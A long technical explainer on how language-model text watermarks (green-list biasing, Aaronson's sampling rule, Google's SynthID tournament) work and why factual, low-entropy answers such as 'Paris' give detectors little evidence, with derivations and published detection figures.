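# Why factual answers are harder to watermark than open-ended text

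## How text is watermarked through word choice

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company that runs the model creates the pattern by using a secret number, called the key, to influence which of several suitable words comes next at many points in a passage. The pattern is entirely in the choice of words, with no invisible characters added. Anyone with the key can later count how often the words match it, and a count well above chance is evidence that the model produced the text.

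Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024. Anthropic announced a similar mark for Claude in August 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act. By December, Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed nineteen models that carry it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies acknowledge that the method works less well on factual answers than on open-ended text. The reason lies in how a language model chooses each word.

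### How a model picks the next word

A language model produces text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At every step, the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to this distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and starts again.

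Two prompts show how different these distributions can be. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and which one appears hardly matters to a reader. "The capital of France is" has one right continuation. Suppose the model gives "overcast", "grey", "windy" and "damp" a probability of 0.25 each after the first prompt, and gives "Paris" 0.999 and "Lyon" 0.001 after the second.

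Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. The four weather words give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, as much uncertainty as two tosses of a fair coin. The capital gives 0.999 × 0.00144 + 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.011 bits. It would take some 175 tokens as predictable as "Paris" to match the entropy of one weather word.

Most tokens fall somewhere in between. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026), an explainer for programmers, gives the example "My favorite fruit is", with mango at 65%, banana at 20%, coconut at 10% and papaya at 5%. The entropy is about 1.4 bits. It contrasts this with "All the world's a", where "stage" has a probability of 99% and the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Well-known facts can be even more predictable. In *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, the machine-learning writer Raschka suggests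 that a well-trained model might give "Berlin" a probability of something like 99.999999% when a user asks for the capital of Germany.

Users and developers can change the spread through a setting called temperature, which divides the raw scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. On a question with one right answer, raising the temperature adds entropy only by making wrong answers more likely. In the example above, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "Paris" to about 0.97 and raises the entropy to about 0.2 bits, so roughly one answer in 33 is "Lyon".

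How much word choice can vary also depends on the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, which describes Google's method, that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the distribution further. So the better a model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it can vary.

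### The green-list rule

The easiest watermark to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed. With the secret key included, it runs like this at every step:

1. The model computes its raw scores for the next token as usual.
2. The software feeds the key and the preceding token into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input.
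3. That number drives a random split of the vocabulary. A fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma), goes on the green list and the rest goes on the red list.
4. The software adds a constant, δ (delta), to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
5. The softmax turns the altered scores into probabilities, and the software samples from them.

The new token then feeds into the next hash, so the lists change at each step. A word that is green after "cold and" may be red after "wet and", so no word becomes conspicuously common overall. The simplest version hashes the preceding token without a key, which lets anyone run the detector. The private version adds the key and can use several preceding tokens.

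The constant's effect depends on how the model's probabilities are distributed. In the paper's experiments, a common setting is δ = 2. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. With a green list that covers half the vocabulary, two of the four weather words might be green and two red. The chance of a green word then rises from 50% to 88%, and the sentence is as good as before. But if "Paris" is red and "Lyon" is green, the probability of "Paris" falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%, so the model still almost always gives the right answer. If "Paris" is green, the model almost always chooses it, as it would have without the watermark.

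Before introducing this soft rule, Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a cruder one that bars red tokens altogether. The cruder rule makes the watermark easy to detect, but it works poorly on predictable text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the rule would bar "Obama" whenever the split made it red.

The green-list rule is a biased watermark because it raises the probability of favoured tokens. A second family of watermarks, called distribution-preserving, distortion-free or unbiased, keeps the model's probabilities the same on average over keys and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick tokens. Google's SynthID-Text belongs to this family in its standard setting, and Claude's mark is a version of it.

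### Detection as a count compared with chance

A detector for the green-list rule needs the text and the key. It does not need the model or the original prompt. It goes through the passage, recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text that has nothing to do with the key, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by luck. The z-score expresses how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

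z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of a 36-token passage in which a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step. On average, 9 tokens would be green by chance, but 28 were, which gives a z-score above 7. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

The detector flags a text when its z-score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that it correctly flags. At a threshold of 4, the false-positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green, a 200-token text needs roughly 128 green tokens to reach that threshold, compared with the 100 expected by chance.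 When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model write continuations of this length for news-style articles, with δ = 2, the continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens and the detection rate was 98.4%.

Later studies often fix the false-positive rate at 1%, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 2.3, and report the detection rate at that level. A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every text will also flag all the watermarked ones.

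### What Google and Anthropic claim

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024), which announced the text watermark in Gemini, says the method is "less effective on responses to factual prompts" because such prompts offer "fewer opportunities to adjust the token distribution without affecting the factual accuracy". Its examples are "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a poem by William Wordsworth. It says the watermark works best on output such as essays, theatre scripts and variations on an email. Google's developer guide, *SynthID*, briefly repeats the limitation.

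Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude's watermark is "sparser on factual passages" because fewer word choices there leave the text equally accurate. The only correct word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so the watermark "would have nothing to act on". The same is true of the token after "2 + 2 =".

Each of these statements contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a factual answer carries less signal, which makes the watermark harder to detect. The second is that adding more signal may alter the fact and mislead the reader. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in 2023, using "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a short loop of computer code as examples. A person and a machine would finish either one in nearly the same way, so it is hard to tell from the finished text who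 wrote it. Any watermark strong enough to change the ending would also make the text worse by putting an unexpected token there.

An operator using a biased watermark has to choose between protecting a token like "Paris" and getting a signal from it. With "Paris" on the red list, the chance of naming the wrong capital of France is 0.7% at δ = 2. Raising δ to 5, another value that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, increases that chance to 13%. The key then has a real influence on the token, so the detector gets more evidence, but that evidence comes from wrong answers. The weather sentence avoids this problem. At δ = 5, a green word follows 99% of the time, and all four candidates are still fine.

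Both companies attribute the weak signal to their choice to favor accuracy. Anthropic goes a little further and says that "the watermark isn't applied" where an exact output is required. This could mean that the watermark is deliberately switched off below some level of entropy, or only that one token is so likely that the key cannot affect the outcome. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that no company has disclosed whether it uses such an entropy cut-off.

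Researchers disagree about whether watermarking preserves accuracy in practice. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the relevant facts in the prompt and compared answers with and without a watermark. Factual accuracy was lower with all six methods they tested, including a version of SynthID. The errors they describe affect fact tokens, such as names, dates and numbers, which are not always predictable. A date that the model has only partly learned may have high entropy even though only one value is correct. Conversely, a predictable token may carry no fact, such as "time" after "Once upon a".

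### One word, a list, an explanation, a medical answer

Factual text varies in how hard it is to watermark. A watermark can't be detected in a one-word answer, both because the answer is too short and because it usually has low entropy. With half the vocabulary green, a passage needs at least 16 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, even if every token is green. The watermark is therefore as undetectable in a one-word reply to "name a fruit", which has many possible answers, as it is in "Paris". *WaterSearch* (2025), which proposes a different way of embedding the mark, rightly tests short text and low-entropy text separately. An experiment comparing one-word facts with page-long essays would measure the effect of length at least as much as the effect of factuality.

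Lists have more tokens but often leave the model little more freedom in choosing them. The member states of the European Union can be listed correctly in any order, so in principle there are 27 choices for the first item and one for the last. In practice, a model may well list them alphabetically, which removes most of that freedom. Fixed formats have a similar effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues include among their failures a continuation of an ice-hockey report full of times, scores and save percentages. Its z-score was 2.40, well below the threshold of 4, while a passage about the Bee Gees' career, from the same model with the same settings, reached 12.73.

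In a long explanation, the names and dates leave little choice of tokens, but the sentences around them can be worded in many ways. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect a predictable stretch to do little harm to the watermark as long as the passage around it has enough entropy in total. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that when models write out their reasoning, most tokens have low entropy and a minority have high entropy, with word endings and pieces of code or mathematics among the most predictable. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) finds that the variety of outputs depends mainly on the type of task, with a very small set of outputs for labelling the sentiment of a text and a wide one for creative writing. The task therefore seems to matter more than the subject, so "Explain how Newton came to write the Principia" should leave far more room for a watermark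 than "What is the title of Newton's most famous work?", although both are factual questions about the same book.

A few paragraphs may not be enough text for the detector to find the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models, using open-ended questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified 39% of the passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used a basic scoring method and could not test Gemini or Claude directly, so the deployed systems may do better. But if detectors often miss open-ended prose of this length, a factual explanation, which allows less freedom in word choice, will not be easier to detect.

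Technical and medical prose is long enough to hold a mark and dense with terms that have no synonym. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, applied the green-list rule to three medical language models and set the detector so strictly that it produced no false positives. These were the detection rates:

| Model | Completing a passage (about 200 tokens) | Answering a question (about 200 tokens) | Summarising a question (under 100 tokens) |
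|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 56.5% |
| BioMistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| MedLlama 8B | 89.0% | 62.0% | 9.1% |

The detector did worst on the short summaries for every model, as expected from their length. On answers of the same length to the same questions, it caught nearly everything from Meditron and BioMistral but just under two thirds of the answers from MedLlama. MedLlama's unmarked answers also had about half the perplexity of the others', which means they were much easier for a scoring model to predict. That fits the entropy explanation, though the three models differ in other ways too. The results show that a medical subject alone is not enough to defeat a detector.

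For this kind of text, the risk to accuracy deserves more attention than the weak signal. Hastuti and colleagues observe that the highly predictable tokens in medical writing are often the critical ones, such as the names of diseases. A 200-token answer contains plenty of ordinary words that can carry the watermark, so a detector can easily identify it even if watermarking has changed one drug name or dose and made the advice wrong.

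## Why fewer choices leave a detector less evidence

A watermark detector computes a score from the text and the key. Suppose a student types "The capital of France is Paris" from memory, and a watermarked model answers a question with the same sentence. Both sentences get the same score, so the detector can't flag the model's without also flagging the student's.

This is why Kirchenbauer and colleagues call it "fundamentally hard" to tell who finished the sentence about the quick brown fox. The argument applies to every kind of watermark, because no test can tell two identical strings apart.

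In one test case, the prompt came from a sports report that went on to quote a player about the young members of his team. The model reproduced that quotation word for word both with and without the watermark. The watermarked version had a z-score of −1.13, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. Because the output matched the published quotation, a detector that flagged it would also have flagged the newspaper's text.

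Storing everything a model writes, so that a suspicious text can be looked up later, would not solve the problem either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was designing a watermark for OpenAI, considered this alternative in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. If the text is a list of the first hundred prime numbers, a match proves very little, since anyone who lists them correctly will produce the same text.

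A detector can infer a text's origin only from choices that could have gone another way. When a model quotes the opening of Genesis, the word after "In the" could hardly be anything but "beginning", so it gives a detector almost no evidence. By contrast, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) notes in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* that two people who each toss a coin 1,000 times will practically never get the same sequence, so a match would be strong evidence of copying.

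### Spike entropy and the expected number of green tokens

Most text is neither fully forced nor fully free, so it helps to know how much evidence a token adds at each level of predictability. For the green-list rule, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a next-token distribution with probabilities p, it is

S = Σ p / (1 + mp)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number m depends on the green list's share of the vocabulary, γ, and on the bias, δ:

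m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, m is about 0.762. Dividing by 1 + mp discounts likely tokens more than rare ones. Spike entropy therefore ranges from 1/1.762, or 0.568, when one token has all the probability, to nearly 1, when the probability is spread over so many tokens that each counts almost in full.

Their Theorem 4.2 uses this quantity to predict how many green tokens a watermarked text will contain. If the average spike entropy over T tokens is at least S, the expected number of green tokens G satisfies

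E[G] ≥ [γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))] × S × T

To derive the formula, we start with one candidate token of probability p, which has probability γ of being on the green list. If it is green, the watermark multiplies its weight by e^δ, and the softmax then divides by the new total, which is 1 plus (e^δ − 1) times the probability the model originally gave to green tokens. That green probability varies from split to split, but it averages p + γ(1 − p) when our token is green. Because 1/x is convex, using this average in place of the varying amount cannot make the result too high. Adding up the results for every token in the vocabulary gives the theorem.

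With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, the expression in square brackets is 0.881, so the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.881 × S. When the next token is certain, this lower bound is 0.881 × 0.568 = 0.5, the share expected by chance. When the distribution is very widely spread, the bound is 88%.

The theorem gives a lower bound, and the true share can be a good deal higher. The four equally likely weather words have a spike entropy of 0.840, so the theorem guarantees at least 74% green. Averaging over every way the four words could be split between the two lists gives 81%.

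### Ninety tokens or 4,900

The green share determines how long a text has to be. Write g for the share of green tokens. With half the vocabulary green, the z-score formula becomes

z = (gT − T/2) / (√T/2) = 2(g − ½)√T

Setting z to 4 and solving for T gives

T = 4 / (g − ½)²

The news-style continuations that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated had an average spike entropy of 0.807. At that value, the guaranteed green share is 0.711, which is 0.211 above chance, so T is 4/0.211², or about 90 tokens (a long paragraph). If the spike entropy falls to 0.60, the guaranteed share drops to about 0.528, which is 0.0285 above chance, and T rises to about 4,900 tokens (several pages).

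When spike entropy falls by a quarter, from 0.807 to 0.60, the detector needs about 55 times as much text. The increase is so large because the minimum spike entropy is 0.568. The first value is 0.239 above that minimum and the second is only 0.032 above it, which is smaller by a factor of 7.4. The length of text needed grows with the square of that factor, which is about 55.

The square appears because the surplus of green tokens grows faster than the random variation. Doubling the text doubles the expected surplus but increases the random variation only by a factor of √2, since lucky and unlucky tokens partly cancel out. The z-score is the surplus divided by that variation, so it grows with the square root of the length. If each token adds half as much surplus, the text has to be four times as long to reach the same score.

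Real passages may need more or fewer tokens than these two lengths. At 90 tokens the expected z-score is 4, so roughly half of such passages would still score below 4 by chance. Passages can also score far higher than the theorem guarantees. The passage about the Bee Gees had a spike entropy of 0.68, which guarantees an expected z-score of only about 2.8 over 200 tokens, but it scored 12.73. A more lenient threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, reduces the two lengths to about 30 and 1,700 tokens, though the ratio between them stays the same.

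### The 2023 experiment

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the theory with their results from about 500 news continuations, each 200 tokens long, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. For a text of average spike entropy, the theorem gives an expected count of at least 142.2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of at most 6.4. From these figures they calculated a detection rate of 98.6%, close to the 98.4% they observed.

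The close match is partly a coincidence. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, well above the guaranteed minimum, and at that average the detector would miss a typical text only about once in two million tries. The misses came from atypical texts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of the texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 of the others. The eight or so misses must therefore have been among the 125 excluded texts, a miss rate of around 6% for that group.

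The failures they show fall into two types, both common in factual writing. In the first, the model had apparently memorised its source, as with the player's quotation, which had a spike entropy of 0.58. In the second, a template determined most of the tokens, as in the ice-hockey report, which had a spike entropy of 0.62.

Increasing the bias from δ = 1 to δ = 5 raised the detection rate from 76.7% to 99.6%. A stronger bias also makes answers like "Lyon" more likely.

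These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because OPT-1.3B is tiny by current standards and its task was to continue news stories, which leaves more freedom than answering a question. A model with more knowledge and more confident word predictions will produce more texts like those in the lowest quarter. Only measurement can show how much entropy today's models have when they answer factual questions.

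Factual prose tends to repeat names, which can also mislead the detector. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair appears, so an article written by a person could pick up forty green tokens from a single random assignment. To prevent such false alarms, the researchers who ran the experiment count each pair of tokens only once. This can also make the detector more sensitive, because repeated phrases usually have low entropy and dilute the count.

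### A limit on watermarks that users cannot notice

The numbers so far depend on the green-list rule, and another design might extract more evidence from the same text. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) looked for a more general limit. They call a watermark undetectable if a user without the key has no feasible way to tell whether it is on, even after sending the model many prompts of their own choosing. Such a watermark cannot lower the quality of the text, since any drop in quality would reveal it.

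If a model has only one possible response to a prompt, a watermark meant to go unnoticed can't be added, because any change to the response would be noticeable. Christ and colleagues measure the empirical entropy of a response, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model produces exactly that output. If the model answers "Paris" with 99.9% probability, that answer has about 0.0014 bits of empirical entropy, while a 200-token passage averaging 2 bits per token has about 400.

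"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that an undetectable scheme has to leave outputs with low empirical entropy unmarked. An output with 10 bits of empirical entropy turns up about once in every thousand tries. A user can ask the same question many thousands of times, count how often each answer appears and compare the counts with those from an unmarked model. If the watermark affected these answers often enough to be useful, the counts would differ and the user could detect it. Nobody can do this with a 400-bit passage, because the same passage would practically never appear twice.

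Entropy has to be measured for each individual output, because an average over all of a model's responses can mislead. Christ and colleagues describe a model that gives a fixed, empty reply 99% of the time and a random string of 10,000 bits the other 1%. Its responses average more than 100 bits of entropy, as much as fifty of the weather words, but no undetectable watermark can mark more than about 1% of them. Much the same is true of a model that usually answers "Paris" and occasionally writes an essay.

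One watermarking scheme shows how the detector's evidence depends on entropy. It first converts tokens into bits, or ones and zeros. For each bit, the key supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the bit is a 1 if that number is no greater than the model's probability of a 1. The detector recomputes these numbers and uses them to score each bit. The average score is exactly 1 in unmarked text and higher by ln 2 times the bit's entropy in marked text. A bit that was certain has the same average score in both, so it adds random variation but no evidence.

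That variation grows with the square root of the length L, so the entropy needed for detection also grows with √L. A text four times longer needs twice as much entropy, but if it supplies entropy at a steady rate, it has four times as much. This is why watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. In the published version of their paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) cite linguistic research which finds that this rate is roughly constant in natural language, and they conclude that "enough entropy" informally means "long enough". This works for an essay but not for a list of prime numbers, which can go on for pages and contain almost no entropy.

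Short answers are also harder to mark in this scheme because the software samples without a watermark until it has collected a set amount of entropy. It then uses that entropy to help generate the random numbers for the rest of the text. With a threshold of 128 bits, a common size for a cryptographic key, marking can start after about 64 tokens if they are as unpredictable as the weather word, or after about 11,000 if they are as predictable as "Paris".

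The green-list rule is not subject to this limit because it changes the model's probabilities and so is not undetectable in this sense. An operator can always strengthen the signal by changing those probabilities further.

### How the required length grows as entropy falls

Aaronson had already worked out how the length of the text depends on its entropy. His watermark, like that of Christ and colleagues, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged as far as a user can tell. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he said he had proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

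log(1/error) / H²

where H is the average entropy per token. Extra confidence is cheap under this formula. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the length, whereas halving the entropy quadruples it. For text with very little to work with, his example was a request for the first 200 prime numbers, where perhaps only the spacing and formatting can vary. The formula gives no absolute lengths, but Aaronson reported in his lecture that "a few hundred tokens" seemed to be enough in OpenAI's prototype.

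The formula describes how much text is sufficient for one particular detector. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, showed that the best possible scheme needs less. If every token has the same distribution, the length grows with (1/H) × log(1/H), which is much gentler than 1/H² when H is small. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gives a simple minimum for any scheme that preserves the model's probabilities and works token by token:

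n ≥ ln(1/(4e)) / H

Here e is the permitted rate of both false positives and misses, and H is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If e is 1%, the whole text needs an average of at least 4.64 bits of entropy, even if the detector has a copy of the model. A one-word answer to "name a fruit" has about 1.4 bits, well below that minimum.

The table applies both approaches to the earlier prompts, assuming a text in which every token is as free to vary as the prompt's next word. The green-list columns use a green list of half the vocabulary, a bias of 2, and exact shares of green tokens instead of the theorem's lower bound.

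| Every token as free as the word after | Entropy (bits) | Green tokens | Length for an expected z-score of 4 | Minimum length from Lattimore's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today was cold and" | 2.0 | 81.0% | 42 | 3 |
| "My favorite fruit is" | 1.4 | 74.8% | 65 | 4 |
| "All the world's a" | 0.08 | 51.7% | 13,800 | 58 |
| "The capital of France is" | 0.011 | 50.2% | 1.2 million | 408 |

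The two length columns use different standards of proof, so it makes more sense to compare values within a column than across a row. From the top row to the bottom, the entropy falls by a factor of about 175, and the minimum length rises by roughly the same factor. The green-list length rises by a factor of nearly 30,000, or about 175 squared.

Whether a better detector could get near the lower figures depends partly on how entropy is spread through the text. Lattimore compares two cases. In the first, every token is slightly uncertain, with a small probability β of being the less likely option. The length needed for detection then grows roughly with 1/β, and a detector he proposes can achieve this. In the second, most tokens are forced, and a share β are free choices between two equally likely words. The length needed then grows roughly with 1/β², so if one token in a hundred is free instead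 of one in ten, the text has to be about 100 times as long.

Factual prose probably resembles the second case more, with fixed names, dates and terms separated by words that could have been different. The detector can't distinguish the forced tokens from the free ones, so random variation in the forced tokens obscures the signal from the free ones. Lattimore proves that, without access to the model, no detector can do much better unless it gives more weight to positions where tokens are likely to be free.

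His improvements are also mostly theoretical so far. In brief tests on real language, the new detector did slightly worse than Aaronson's original one.

### Forced phrases in long passages, and answers of one line

A few forced names and titles weaken the watermark in a long explanation only slightly. In the 2023 experiment, about 80% of the tokens were green, which gives a 200-token passage a z-score of 8.4. Adding a book title of ten forced tokens, half of them green by chance, would lower the score to 8.2. If half of the 200 tokens were forced and the rest stayed as free as before, the expected score would be 4.2, still just above the threshold.

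A longer passage can contain a larger share of forced tokens and still be detected. For an expected score of 4, about 95 of 200 tokens (48%) have to be free, compared with about 300 of 2,000 (15%). The required number of free tokens grows with the square root of the length, as does the required entropy in the scheme of Christ and colleagues. They also designed a version that can find the mark in any continuous stretch with enough entropy, so a freely worded commentary would remain detectable next to a long quotation.

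This tolerance has limits. Android Authority reports that when a user asks Claude to proofread a text, only the corrections carry the watermark. Suppose the text has 500 tokens and Claude replaces 20 of them. Under the green-list rule, with the same 80% green share among the replacements, the expected z-score for the whole text would be about 0.5, indistinguishable from chance.

Räz points out that if some groups have more use for low-entropy text than others, detectors will miss more of the machine-written text that matters to those groups. For instance, a watermark would help a publisher of reference tables less than it would help a publisher of essays.

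A one-line answer has no surrounding text to provide more evidence, and the identity argument then gives an exact limit on detection. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag "Paris" under at most 1% of possible keys, because people write that answer too. So the model can answer "Paris" and be flagged at most 1% of the time, however the watermark works. Huang and colleagues prove the general rule that the best achievable detection rate is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the output's probability and the false-positive rate. With "Paris" at 99.9% and "Lyon" at 0.1%, this comes to 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%, barely above the 1% that a detector would achieve by flagging texts at random.

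A single free word helps only a little. With the four weather words, a detector can catch at most 4% of marked answers. Catching all of them at this false-positive rate would require a question with at least 100 possible answers, none with a probability above 1%.

Huang and colleagues show that if the watermark may alter the model's probabilities, the ceiling rises by exactly the amount of probability it moves. To detect half of the answers to the question about France, an operator would have to move about 49% of the probability from "Paris" to other replies. Those replies are wrong if the user has asked for a single word, but if a full sentence is acceptable, some of that probability can go to other ways of saying that the capital is Paris.

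## The view that only detection suffers

Aaronson, Google DeepMind and Anthropic prefer watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged and alter only the random numbers used to choose words. A model that would have answered "Paris" 999 times in 1,000 when asked for the capital of France still does so. Only detection suffers, because such answers give the detector less evidence of the watermark.

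Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The moves are as unpredictable as before, and nobody gains an advantage. But someone who knows pi and later sees the full list of moves can work out that the players probably used it.

The technology blog Daring Fireball disputes this view in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). It argues that model makers use randomness because it improves the prose, so randomness that serves some other purpose must make the prose at least slightly worse.

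Ordinary sampling doesn't always pick the best word, so a watermark doesn't replace the best word with a worse one. The blogger Goedecke traces the worry that watermarking worsens text to a mistaken belief that an unmarked model would write "overcast" and a marked one "grey". A model that prefers "overcast" already writes "grey" some of the time, and the watermark doesn't change how often. The AI writer Mowshowitz points out that servers already normally use pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates, because true randomness is inconvenient to obtain. The watermark uses a different formula of this kind, with a secret key.

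Aaronson argues more bluntly in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (August 2026) that there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, "only ever a cloud of probabilities" from which the software drew one text. He adds that nearly every output comes from a vast number of possible texts, all about equally good. That is plainly true of essays but much less true of arithmetic, and one of his readers joked that a watermarked model would write "2+2=5". Aaronson replied that the watermark acts only where there is entropy, so when the model is certain of a sum, the bits of text that state the answer are left unchanged and carry no watermark.

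### Aaronson's rule

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson began with the easy case, in which several tokens are equally likely under the model. The software uses a key to assign each of these tokens a random-looking number, then picks the token with the largest. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can check that the text contains suspiciously many tokens with high numbers.

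Unequal probabilities need a little more care. Aaronson never published a paper on his method, but Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, set out the general rule and a proof. At every step:

1. The model computes a probability p for each token, as usual.
2. The software hashes the key together with the last few tokens, and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary its own number r, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
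3. It raises each r to the power 1/p and outputs the token with the largest result.

Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it much smaller. An unlikely token has a large 1/p, so it can be chosen only if its r is very close to 1.

Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.75 and "grey" 0.25, so the exponents are 4/3 and 4. If the random number is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey", the results are 0.40 and 0.66, and the sampler picks "grey". If the number for "grey" is 0.7 instead, its result drops to 0.24 and the sampler picks "overcast".

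To find how often "overcast" wins overall, write r for its number. It wins whenever the number for "grey" is below r^(1/3). Since that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is r^(1/3) itself. Averaging over all values of r gives

∫₀¹ r^(1/3) dr = 3/4

which is exactly the probability that the model assigned. With any other probability p in place of 0.75, the exponent becomes (1 − p)/p and the integral comes to p.

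The proof for a whole vocabulary uses logarithms. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of p times a minute. The token whose alarm goes off first is chosen. If the alarms are independent, each one's chance of going off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token is chosen with probability p.

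If "Paris" has a probability of 0.999 and "Lyon" 0.001, the rule's exponent for "Lyon" is 1,000. Even when "Paris" gets a number as low as 0.1, "Lyon" needs one above 0.9977 to win. Averaged over all keys, the rule picks "Lyon" once in 1,000 times, the same rate as with no watermark. The green-list rule with a bias of 2 does worse, picking "Lyon" about 2.4 times in 1,000 when averaged over the ways the two names can fall on the lists.

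Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), says that the lack of any loss in quality was the main thing people found counterintuitive.

### Why "Paris" scores like chance

To check a text, the detector recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. Text independent of the key averages 1 per token. Watermarked text averages more, because a high r makes a token more likely to be chosen.

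The less probable the chosen token was, the higher its random number r tends to be. Fernandez and colleagues derive the distribution of the chosen token's r, and its mean is 1/(1 + p), where p is the token's probability.

| Probability of the chosen token | Average r | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (one of four weather words) | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 0.999 ("Paris") | 0.5003 | 1.0006 |
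| Any token in unmarked text | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The software would have chosen "Paris" with almost any number assigned to it, so the choice provides almost no information about that number. The software runs the same procedure on every token, and the watermark weakens automatically here, so an operator doesn't need to list facts to protect or turn the watermark off for them. This may be all Anthropic means when it says the watermark "isn't applied" to exact answers.

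Predictable text makes detection much harder. Under Aaronson's rule, an expected z-score of 4 would take about 14 tokens if every token were as unpredictable as the weather word, but about 315,000 if every token were as predictable as "Paris". The green-list rule at a bias of 2 would take 42 and 1.2 million, so Aaronson's rule needs less text in both cases but hardly narrows the relative gap between them. In the "Paris" case, about nine-tenths of the tiny surplus comes from the rare draws in which "Lyon" is chosen, so the correct answers carry even less signal than the total suggests.

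Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect of entropy by varying the temperature. They gave a small chatbot, Guanaco-7B, 1,000 everyday instructions, marked its answers with Aaronson's rule and set the detector to a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The detection rate was 43% at a temperature of 0.8, 59% at 0.9, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1. A company could therefore strengthen the mark by raising the temperature, but the model would then give more answers like "Lyon". The guarantee covers only the model's distribution at the chosen temperature, so it doesn't protect against a bad choice of temperature.

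### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities intact by a different route, a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a deployed model, gives a compact description. With m secret keys, the software does the following at each step:

1. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution. The same token can turn up many times.
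2. It pairs the candidates off. A hash of the round's key, the preceding tokens and the candidate gives each candidate a 0 or a 1.
3. In each pair, a 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners go on to the next round, which uses the next key. The token left after m rounds is the output.

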